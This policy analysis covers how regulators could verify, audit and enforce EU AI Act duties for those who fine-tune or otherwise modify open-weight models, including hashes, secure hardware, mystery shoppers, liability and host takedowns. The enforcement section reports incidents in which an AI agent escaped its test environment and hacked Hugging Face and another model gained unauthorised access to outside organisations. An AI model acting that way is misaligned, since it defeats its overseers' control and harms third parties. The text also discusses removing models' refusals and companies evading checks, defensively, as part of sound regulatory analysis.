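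None of this shows that the training was harmless. A modifier could give a valid proof that it had fine-tuned a model on 6,000 pieces of insecure code. A proof of training also wouldn't cover abliteration, which edits weights without training. The size of the change in the weights doesn't help much either. One real fine-tune in Bin Adil and Aamir's test differed so little from its base that their tool labelled it a compressed copy. To find out how much a modification matters, an inspector usually has to compare how the original and modified models behave, using measures such as those Pacchiardi and colleagues propose.

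### Did the modifier test the released version?

A company could test one version of a model and release another, deliberately or by mistake. This is easy to check by comparing the files' hashes, which are short codes computed from files of any size. The same file always gives the same code, changing a single digit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code under a modern hash function.

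Suppose Example Travel, the invented company from the specimen record, sends TravelDesk-8B to an outside evaluator. The evaluator hashes the weights file, runs the safety tests and puts the full hash, which begins 7c1e, in its report. A week later, an inspector downloads the model from Hugging Face and computes the same hash. This proves that the weights on the site are identical to the ones the evaluator hashed. If the evaluator also ran the tests on those weights, the results apply to the model people are downloading.

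The match doesn't prove that the tests were any good or that the model is safe. It also doesn't show that the assistant on the company's website uses this file, or the system prompt and output filter that the evaluator used. If the evaluator never saw the file and the company wrote the report itself, the match shows only that the company attached its claims to the right weights.

A model's hash may not match even when its answers are much the same, because quantising the model or just saving it in a different format changes the hash. The company should therefore publish a hash for every version it releases and say which ones it tested. The record should also cover the small files that control how the model splits text into tokens and formats conversations, since changing those can alter its behaviour while the weights stay the same.

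The evaluator can add a digital signature to the record by signing the hash, the date, the test settings and the results with a secret key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to confirm that the evaluator signed them and that nobody has altered them since. If each signed record also gave the hash of the model the modifier started from, an inspector could follow a chain of modifiers. Signatures would also let an evaluator deny a forged report, but they don't show that the signed results are true.

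### Tests in secure hardware

Secure hardware could let an evaluator test a modified model when the modifier won't share the weights and the evaluator won't share its test questions. The modifier loads the model, and the evaluator loads the questions, into a protected part of a computer that the machine's owner can't read or alter. The hardware runs the test and signs a statement containing the result and the hashes of the model and the test program. An inspector can then check the signature and compare the model's hash with that of the released version.

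Xia and colleagues point out that using secure hardware replaces trust in the modifier with trust in the company that made the hardware. Memory is also limited. Jin and colleagues found that training even a fairly small image model entirely inside secure hardware took about 30 times as long, and their larger language models didn't fit. But running a test needs much less memory than training, and secure versions of AI chips are becoming available. A dishonest modifier could still run the test many times and submit only the best result, so the authority should require a record of every attempt.

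Cryptographic proofs can do part of the same job. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to prove how well a committed model performs on texts that an auditor chooses, without revealing the weights. For a 13-billion-parameter model and a text of 512 tokens, the operations it covered took 131 seconds to prove and less than half a second to check. The proving time doesn't depend on how long the training took, because the proof is about the finished model. The proven score measures how well the model meets its training objective, so an authority would need to adapt the method to prove that the model refuses harmful requests.

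### Independent auditors

An outside auditor can often rerun the tests instead. For an open-weight model, the auditor should download the public release, so that the company can't supply a specially prepared copy, and test it with prompts the company hasn't seen. If the company reported that the model refused 80% of 500 prompts and the auditor finds that it refuses 77% of 500 comparable ones, chance could easily explain the difference. A result of 60% would be about seven standard errors lower and would need an explanation.

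For a closed model, the auditor needs access to the company's test system, the full set of results and the staff who ran the tests. With only the final report, the auditor would mostly be checking the company's arithmetic. An auditor who depends on modifiers for paid work also has a reason to be lenient, so an authority could assign auditors from an approved list and rerun a few of their tests. The European Commission acknowledges that outside evaluation is still developing and that evaluators' methods may be inconsistent at first, so two honest audits could reach different conclusions.

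### Are the safeguards still in place?

If an inspector downloads a model in March and finds the same hash in June, the weights haven't changed and she has little reason to repeat the same tests, though new ones could still reveal something. But a company that hosts a model can change the model, the system prompt or the filter at any time, and the public has no file to compare.

An authority with the legal power to demand access could test the live service, but a company that knows the test date can switch its filter on for the day. Mystery shoppers avoid this problem by opening ordinary accounts and mixing harmful requests, worded as customers would word them, with normal questions. Suppose a company turns off its filter on a random 10% of days to reduce costs. Testing once a month would have a 72% chance of finding the filter off at least once in a year, and testing once a week would have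 a more than 99% chance.

The shoppers need to check directly whether safeguards have failed. A fingerprint such as Zhang and colleagues' can show that a service still uses a descendant of the declared base model. But they designed it to survive fine-tuning, so it would probably still match after somebody had removed the model's refusals. A service may also have switched to a smaller or more heavily compressed model than the one it advertises, a problem that Xia and colleagues discuss.

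In principle, a company could attach to every answer a proof that it came from the declared model. Older systems in Xia and colleagues' review take up to 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. A newer one reaches 53 tokens a second with the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on one chip, according to its vendor. If proof systems keep getting faster like that, they could become practical for regulated services quite soon. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) similarly proposes special chips that would issue receipts showing that a deployed model had passed an evaluation or that particular safeguards were running. Neither kind of proof would show that the safeguards were good enough.

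Logs let an inspector check what happened on days when nobody visited. They can show how many requests the filter blocked, when the company changed its settings and how it handled complaints. The company could edit the logs before handing them over, but this would be harder to hide if it had to send the authority a hash of each day's log that evening, because a log edited later would not match its hash. The authority wouldn't have to see customers' conversations unless it opened an investigation.

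Daily hashes don't reveal conversations that the company never logged. Mystery shoppers can help, because the inspector knows exactly what they asked and when. If the company leaves a random 5% of conversations out of the log, and shoppers held 60 conversations, there is a 95% chance that at least one of theirs is missing. The company could instead leave out only the conversations that went badly, so the inspector should first check the log for the shoppers' most harmful requests.

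None of these checks on a live service reaches someone who has downloaded the weights and runs the model at home.

| Duty | Evidence | Access needed | Main error | Readiness for use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the base model | Comparison of weights | Both sets of weights | Misses distilled models and some disguised ones | Ready for open-weight models |
| Name the base model | Comparison of answers | Queries to the modified model; the suspected base and control models | Mistakes similar training for shared ancestry | Ready as a lead, but not as proof |
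| Report training compute | Cloud bills and compute formulas | Billing records, model size and token count | Misses work done elsewhere; counts unrelated work | Ready for large projects |
| Document the training | Cryptographic proof or spot checks | Cooperation during training | A valid record of harmful training | Research, up to about 14 billion parameters |
| Test the released version | File hashes and signed records | The tested and released files | Treating a match as proof of safety | Ready |
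| Test the released version | Test in secure hardware | Cooperation from modifier and evaluator | Flawed hardware, or only the best attempt reported | Suitable for trials |
| Test the released version | Independent audit | Weights, or the company's test system and results | Inconsistent methods; dependence on the client | Ready for basic tests; specialists are scarce |
| Maintain safeguards | Repeat tests and mystery shoppers | The weights, or ordinary customer accounts | Misses failures between visits | Ready |
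| Monitor and report incidents | Logs with daily hashes | The company's records | Misses conversations never recorded | Ready for hosted services, impossible for downloaded copies |

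## Enforcement and liability

Regulators need a way to stop modifiers who break the rules, and people harmed by a modified model may want compensation. In the EU, the European Commission can now punish breaches of the rules on general-purpose models only when a provider commits them, and very few modifiers are providers. The others face a greater risk from lawsuits, enforcement of licence terms and action by the websites that host their models.

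### From complaint to fine

Suppose a company, Example Labs, continues training an open-weight model with systemic risk, using half as much compute as the original developer did. It then sells access to the modified model in the EU without testing it. Its compute use is above the one-third threshold, so Example Labs is the provider of a model with systemic risk and has broken the AI Act.

Somebody first has to report a possible breach to the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office has launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other people's models. An employee of Example Labs could use the whistleblower tool, and a customer who never received the model's documentation could use the reporting channel.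 Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11 understanding fines under the AI Act* notes that a panel of independent experts can also send an alert if it suspects that a model poses systemic risk.

The AI Office would probably begin by requesting the company's test results and training records under Article 91. If Example Labs doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for not replying, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains. The Commission can also fine the company for a false or incomplete answer.

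Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate the model and demand access to it. If the evaluation confirms that the model is dangerous, Article 93 lets the Commission order Example Labs to comply with the Act, reduce the risk or take the model off the market. In September 2026, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

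Before imposing a fine under Article 101, the Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, send it the preliminary findings and let it respond. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum once turnover exceeds €500 million. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the amount depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and the Commission must take into account any commitments the company has made. Example Labs could then challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

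### The AI Office and national authorities

Only the Commission enforces the rules on models, but responsibility for AI systems is divided. Since the 2026 amendments, the AI Office has had exclusive responsibility for a system if the same company or corporate group made both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* adds that the AI Office also supervises systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include systems covered by certain product laws, some high-risk systems, and systems that police, border authorities, courts or banks use.

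National authorities supervise the other systems, including most of those that modifiers build. A travel company that lightly fine-tunes Alibaba's model for its booking assistant would deal with its national authority. If Example Labs sold a chatbot based on its own heavily modified model, it would deal with the AI Office for both the model and the chatbot. A national authority that suspects a breach involving a system the AI Office supervises can ask the Office to act. The Office then has four months to say whether it will, and a chatbot could keep giving people dangerous advice during that time.

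The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the AI Office power to investigate the systems it supervises. The Office can send a "simple request", which a company may ignore but must not answer falsely, or a formal decision that requires an answer. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with a judge's permission where national law requires it. The Office can also make a company that broke the rules pay the full cost of the investigation.

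A company can end a case by offering commitments, which the AI Office can make binding. If the company breaks them or defies an order, the AI Office can impose a penalty for each day of delay, up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. For a company with a turnover of €36.5 million, that is up to €5,000 a day. The AI Office can act on a continuing breach until five years after it ends. It must publish its decisions and name the company.

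Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists the maximum fines, and Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement* gives the special rule for small firms.

| Breach | Enforced by | Maximum, whichever is higher | Small firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties of model providers | Commission | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Same maximum |
| Banned AI practices | AI Office or national authority | €35 million or 7% | The lower amount |
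| Other duties for AI systems | AI Office or national authority | €15 million or 3% | The lower amount |
| False information about AI systems | AI Office or national authority | €7.5 million or 1% | The lower amount |

A start-up with a turnover of €2 million that breaks the rules on high-risk systems can be fined at most €60,000. If it becomes a model provider and breaks the rules for providers, the maximum is €15 million, 250 times as much. The fine must still be proportionate, so the Commission is unlikely to demand that much, but the maximum could easily frighten a small modifier.

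Many national authorities have been slow to prepare. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their single point of contact would be, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The travel company's breach might therefore go unnoticed longer than Example Labs's.

### The first enforcement actions

The Commission's powers over models took effect on 2 August 2026, and on 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received them, but did not name any. The questions covered how the developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies also received requests about copyright.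 They had either failed to publish the required summary of their training data or ignored earlier informal questions.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies involved in the first test of the rules. According to the summary of that report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the requests followed two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The subjects that Virkkunen listed in October closely match those she gave in August, so these may be the same requests.

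None of these accounts names a company that the AI Office questioned for modifying another developer's model. Euractiv doesn't name the 30 or so companies that received copyright requests, so a large modifier could be among them. All the reported actions against model providers are requests for information rather than orders or fines.

The AI Office's limited capacity is another reason to expect few cases against modifiers. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A unit this small will sensibly concentrate on the developers of the most capable models.

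### Dangerous changes by people who are not providers

If somebody uses a few hundred prompts and almost no compute to remove the refusals from the model Example Labs started with, they probably aren't a model provider, so the Commission can't use Articles 91, 92, 93 or 101 against them, however dangerous the new version is. The Commission can ask the original developer what precautions it took, but the developer can't recall somebody else's copy.

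Hacker and Holweg would treat this person as a provider because the change sharply raises risk, regardless of the resources it took. The Commission follows its own, narrower guidelines, so the broader reading would matter only if a court or a future amendment adopted it.

Other laws still apply to people who modify models, but each covers only part of the problem:

- **The AI Act's rules on systems.** These can still cover a company that turns a chatbot into recruitment software. CERRE describes less certain cases, such as staff who use a general assistant to compare the skills of job applicants but rank them by hand.
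- **Data-protection law.** The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies to personal data used in fine-tuning, as Williams and colleagues note. It would cover a travel company that trains on customers' messages, whether or not the resulting model is dangerous.
- **Cybersecurity law.** The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security standards for products with digital elements, including AI systems. It concerns whether attackers can break into the product, rather than whether the product would help someone attack others.
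- **Discrimination law.** A company whose modified model unfairly rejects customers because of their ethnicity can be liable even if it took care.
- **Criminal law.** Prosecutors can pursue someone who builds a model for a ransomware gang. They would have a much weaker case against someone who posts an "uncensored" model for everybody, because they would usually have to show some knowledge of the crime or intention to help.

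Under the European Union's regulation amending the AI Act, the bans on sexual-image systems do not prevent criminal prosecution for the same conduct. But if the penalty under the AI Act is itself criminal in nature, the authorities must respect the rule against punishing someone twice.

None of these laws clearly forbids publishing a capable text model without refusals. If nobody uses the model to cause harm, or nobody can trace the harm, the modifier may face no legal consequence.

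### When a modifier becomes a manufacturer

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product, even if it was not careless. The EU revised its Product Liability Directive in late 2024 to include software and AI explicitly. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the changes into national law, and the new rules cover products that reach the market after that date.

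The directive covers death and injury, damage to consumers' property, and the loss or corruption of their data. It does not cover discrimination or damage to reputation. It also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so most hobbyists on Hugging Face are not liable under it. A company that puts a hobbyist's model into a product it sells can still be liable for that product.

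Under Article 8(2), a modifier becomes a manufacturer by substantially modifying a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then making it available on the market. The control condition matters for closed fine-tuning services, where the developer runs the training and keeps the weights. The developer could find it hard to argue that the change happened outside its control. The customer might then not count as a new manufacturer of the model, and the developer might remain liable for training data it did not choose.

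When a modifier does become a manufacturer, the period in which victims can sue starts again, but the modifier isn't liable if the defect has nothing to do with the part it changed. That defence is easier to apply to a car with new brakes than to a fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning can change every weight slightly. There may be no unchanged part to point to, so a court would have to compare how the original and modified models behave.

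### Should "new provider" mean "new manufacturer"?

The directive uses the definition of a substantial modification in product-safety law, where there is one. For consumer products, that law is usually the General Product Safety Regulation, under which a change is substantial if it was not foreseen in the original risk assessment, creates a different or greater danger, and was not made by the consumer.

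Hacker and Holweg argue that the AI Act should take precedence because it is the more specific safety law for AI. Anyone who becomes a new provider under the AI Act would then automatically become a new manufacturer under the directive, if they met its other conditions. A company could find out its position under both laws with one test. It would also be odd to judge the same modification differently depending on whether the model ended up in a toy or a standalone app.

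Suppose a clinic spends $5 fine-tuning a model on old medicine leaflets. Its chatbot then tells a patient to take twice the correct dose, and she spends a week in hospital. The original model answers the same question correctly. The clinic used a tiny fraction of the original compute, so it isn't a model provider under the Commission's guidelines. If only a new provider could count as a new manufacturer, the patient could not use Article 8(2) against the clinic. The original developer probably wouldn't be liable either, since its model did not have the fault.

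Hacker and Holweg avoid this result with a broader trigger than the Commission's. In their test, either high compute or a consequence scan that finds a significant new risk is enough, so training on bad medical data could make the clinic both a provider and a manufacturer. The clinic might then also owe the AI Office documentation and a copyright policy. Hacker and Holweg would reduce this burden with lighter duties for modifiers, which would require new legislation.

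The patient might also rely on the directive's own definition of a substantial modification, which applies where product-safety law sets no threshold. It covers a change to a product's performance, purpose or type that the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee and that creates a new hazard or raises the risk. The AI Act defines substantial modification for systems, not models, so a court could decide that no threshold exists for a fine-tuned model and apply the directive's definition, which the clinic's change might well meet.

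It would be better to count every new provider as a manufacturer without requiring every manufacturer to be a new provider. The Commission has good reasons to require copyright policies and systemic-risk assessments only for large projects, but those reasons have no bearing on whether a patient should get compensation, so her claim shouldn't depend on how many FLOP the clinic used to modify the model.

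The patient may have a simpler claim, because a clinic that puts its own name on a chatbot is probably its manufacturer, regardless of what the clinic did to the model. The definition of a substantial modification matters more for a company that sells a modified model for others to build on.

### Negligence

Many victims will have to sue for negligence, either because the directive doesn't cover their kind of harm or because the modifier isn't a manufacturer. They generally have to show that the modifier owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and thereby caused the harm. Which precautions are reasonable depends on how much control each party has, according to Hacker and Holweg, and a firm's small size is generally no excuse.

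American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose a safety test takes a day of staff time, costs $400, and lowers the chance of a $1 million injury from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. The test reduces expected harm by $1,000, so skipping it looks careless. Because a basic test of whether a modified model still refuses harmful requests costs so little, modifiers may find it increasingly hard to justify skipping one.

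Hacker and Holweg expect courts in these cases to use the AI Act's rules as a guide to reasonable care, perhaps even for companies that the rules do not bind. Some countries, including Germany, also let a victim sue directly over a breach of a law that protects individuals. A direct suit of this kind doesn't work against a modifier below the threshold, because that modifier has broken none of the model duties.

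A modifier's duty can grow when someone reports a problem. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that Google could be liable for defamatory suggestions in its search box if it failed to act after learning of them. One woman had complained that typing her name produced the suggestion "prostitute". Hacker and Holweg think the same reasoning applies to people who fine-tune models. A modifier who ignores a credible report of dangerous medical advice would therefore be in a much worse legal position than one who never received it.

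The original developer can also be liable, for example if it gives inadequate warnings about a model's known limits. Developers have known for years that fine-tuning a model, even on harmless data, can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. A developer that sells a fine-tuning service without mentioning this would have trouble arguing that the loss of refusals was unforeseeable.

### Proving that the modification caused the harm

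Comparing the original and modified models, as Hacker and Holweg propose, settles the cases in which only the modified version gives the harmful answer. It is harder to assign blame when both versions sometimes give it. Let *p* be the share of trials in which the original gives the harmful answer and *q* the share for the modified version. If the modification only added failures and corrected none, the chance that it caused a particular harmful answer is

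(*q* − *p*)/*q*

Suppose a modified model gives a wrong dose in 20 of 50 trials. The chance that the modification caused a given wrong dose is 90% if the original model errs in 2 of 50 trials, but 10% if it errs in 18. A court applying the "more likely than not" standard would therefore blame the modification only if it had more than doubled the failure rate. Where both the original developer and the modifier contributed to the harm, Hacker and Holweg would hold both liable, so that the patient could claim the full amount from either and the two companies would divide the cost between themselves.

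This assumes that the patient can get both models, along with the conversation and the exact version and settings in use that day. A closed model may have changed since, and the clinic may have deleted its logs. The revised directive eases the burden of proof by letting courts order disclosure and, in some technically complex cases, presume a defect or a causal link. Ordinary negligence law usually leaves that burden on the victim. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped, but the Commission withdrew it, which Hacker and Holweg regret.

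Liability is even harder to establish when a third person misuses a modified model. If a poisoner uses an "uncensored" model, the victim's family would have to show that the modifier should have foreseen the crime and that the model made a difference. The second is hard to prove if the poisoner also used other models or a book. Courts are also often reluctant to hold a supplier responsible for a crime that someone else chose to commit. Liability therefore works much better for accidents among a product's own users than for misuse that endangers other people.

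### Licences and contracts

An original developer can act against a modifier without waiting for a regulator if its terms allow this. A developer that runs a fine-tuning service can close the account of a customer who breaks its terms. Open-weight licences can also forbid certain uses, but the developer cannot enforce them by closing an account.

Many contracts also contain an indemnity, a promise to cover the other party's costs if somebody sues. Meta's Llama licences, for instance, require users to indemnify Meta against claims arising from their use or distribution of the model. This moves the cost to the modifier, but a victim can still sue Meta, and the indemnity is worth little if the modifier has no money. A small modifier usually can't negotiate these terms, so it may have to pay even if the fault is in the original model.

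Developers have reasons not to enforce a licence. A lawsuit is expensive and may annoy the community that makes the model popular, and the money at stake is often trivial. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects model weights. If it doesn't, a developer may have only a contract claim against people who accepted the licence, and someone who got the weights from a third party may not have accepted it. Some licences are so permissive that removing a model's refusals doesn't breach them.

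Most public disputes have ended without a court ruling. Users who recognised Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's Composer 2 pointed out that Moonshot's licence requires very large commercial products to display the model's name. Moonshot said that Cursor had used the model through an authorised partner, and Cursor admitted that it should have credited Kimi from the start. In 2024, two Stanford students apologised and withdrew their Llama3-V model after Chinese researchers showed that it closely matched their own MiniCPM model.

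Both disputes were about credit, and reputational pressure was enough to settle them because Cursor and the students were publicly known and cared what other developers thought. Reputational pressure would have little effect on an anonymous account whose followers want a model without safeguards.

In 2023, somebody leaked the weights of Meta's first Llama model. Meta sent takedown notices to websites that were helping people download the weights, and some links disappeared, but copies continued to circulate.

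### Removal by model hosts

A host can remove a model in minutes without proving anything in court. In 2022 the machine-learning researcher Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned an open model on posts from a section of the 4chan forum known for racism and uploaded it to Hugging Face as GPT-4chan. Hugging Face first restricted access and then disabled downloads, but people had already copied the model by then.

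A larger removal followed in May 2025, when Civitai banned models that depict real people under pressure from the companies that process its card payments. The ban probably made these models harder for a casual visitor to find, but in July the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

Payment companies can evidently get a host to act more quickly than a regulator can. They are also unaccountable. A card company doesn't have to publish evidence, hear the modifier's side or distinguish a deepfake model from a lawful one that it finds embarrassing.

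Hosts do not delete a model just because someone has removed its refusals, so "uncensored" models can be among the most popular on Hugging Face. These models are generally legal.

### Foreign, anonymous and shell-company modifiers

The AI Act applies to a company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based (Article 2, text from Osborne Clarke). The Commission's new powers also apply regardless of where a company has its headquarters (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A large American or Chinese company with European customers has a lot to lose by refusing to pay a fine, but a modifier with no assets in the EU can ignore one if their country won't enforce it. The AI Office also has no power to enter premises outside the EU.

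Anonymity also complicates enforcement. Many modifiers on Hugging Face publish under a pseudonym, so an authority may have to ask the host for an email address or payment record. These can identify a careless person, but someone who used a throwaway address and a privacy service may be impossible to find at reasonable cost.

A company can also avoid liability by working through a subsidiary. Suppose a parent company sets up a subsidiary with €10,000, has it fine-tune and release a dangerous model, and closes it when a victim sues. The victim might win a judgment for €1 million but collect only €10,000. Courts usually hold a parent responsible for its subsidiary only in narrow circumstances. A law could apply the duty to whoever controls the work, or require insurance before a company sells a high-risk modified model.

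In 2025, a teenager in New Jersey sued over ClothOff, an app that makes fake nude images. The defendant is a company registered in the British Virgin Islands, and her lawyers believe that the people who run it live in Belarus. It isn't clear whether they modified a model themselves, but someone who did could also register a company in one place and run it from another.

### Fines that are too small or too large

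A company that thinks only about money will compare the cost of complying with the expected fine, which is the size of the fine times the chance of having to pay it. For example, a start-up with a turnover of €2 million can be fined at most €60,000 for breaking the rules on high-risk systems. If the chance of a fine is 5%, the expected fine is at most €3,000, so breaking the rules would be cheaper than spending €20,000 on testing.

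A higher maximum fine doesn't necessarily solve this. Suppose the start-up became a model provider and faced a €15 million fine but had only €200,000. It can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is at most 5% of €200,000, or €10,000, which is still less than the cost of the test. Meanwhile, an honest competitor may abandon a useful project because a single mistake could bankrupt the company.

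Finding more breaches would work better. If the chance of a fine rose from 5% to 40%, the expected cost of the original €60,000 fine would be €24,000, and testing would be cheaper than risking the fine. Regulators could raise that chance by running cheap tests themselves on models that anyone can download, but doing so is much harder for private models.

Real companies also care about their reputation, and many obey the law without doing this calculation. But some malicious modifiers aren't trying to make money and may not fear any fine. Criminal penalties or restrictions on access to the model matter more for them.

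### Safe harbours, graduated penalties and host duties

A safe harbour would protect modifiers who take specified precautions. For instance, a company that ran an approved test, fixed the problems it found and published the results could be exempt from fines, and a court could presume it had been careful. Hacker and Holweg think following an established code may already help show reasonable care, so a safe harbour would partly make an existing advantage more certain.

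The promise of protection would mainly influence unaware modifiers. In the earlier example, 60% of them complied with a testing duty, which prevented about 50 of their 150 risky modifications. If the promise raised compliance to 80%, the duty would prevent about 67. However, companies might run the approved test and check for nothing else. The protection should therefore end when a modifier learns of a fault and does nothing, and it shouldn't prevent an injured patient from claiming compensation under product liability.

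Graduated penalties start with a warning and a deadline, and become heavier only if the modifier doesn't respond. The AI Office's power to accept commitments and then impose daily penalties already works roughly like this for the systems it supervises. A bank that has accidentally weakened its chatbot's refusals would probably fix it after the first letter, so a large fine would add little. But an authority needs to be able to skip steps when someone publishes a dangerous model's weights, because the damage may be irreversible before the first deadline passes.

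The best argument for duties on hosts is that neither remedy works on a modifier whom nobody can find. A host such as Hugging Face is a known company with money and technical staff. Hacker and Holweg would extend duties like those in the EU's Digital Services Act to AI hosts, including some content moderation, reports on what they remove, and a way for users to flag harm. The Act already protects a host from liability for illegal content that it doesn't know about, provided it acts quickly once it finds out. But a model that no longer refuses harmful requests usually isn't illegal content, so a host need not act on a notice about one. Lawmakers would have to define which models a host should restrict, perhaps those derived from a listed group of very capable base models and shown to have lost their safeguards.

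Removal would also send some users to other sources. If one host accounts for 90% of a model's downloads and half of the people it turns away find another copy, removing the model still cuts downloads by 45%, but the people who keep looking are likely to include those with the worst intentions. A host that risks a fine for leaving a model up, but not for taking one down, will tend to remove too many models.

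Hosts could restrict access to the model instead of deleting it. Hugging Face already lets a model's publisher require users to apply before they download it. If the host also verified applicants' identities, a toxicologist could still get the model, and an authority would have a list of people to contact if something went wrong. The host would have to protect that list, because criminals could use it to find someone to steal the model from.
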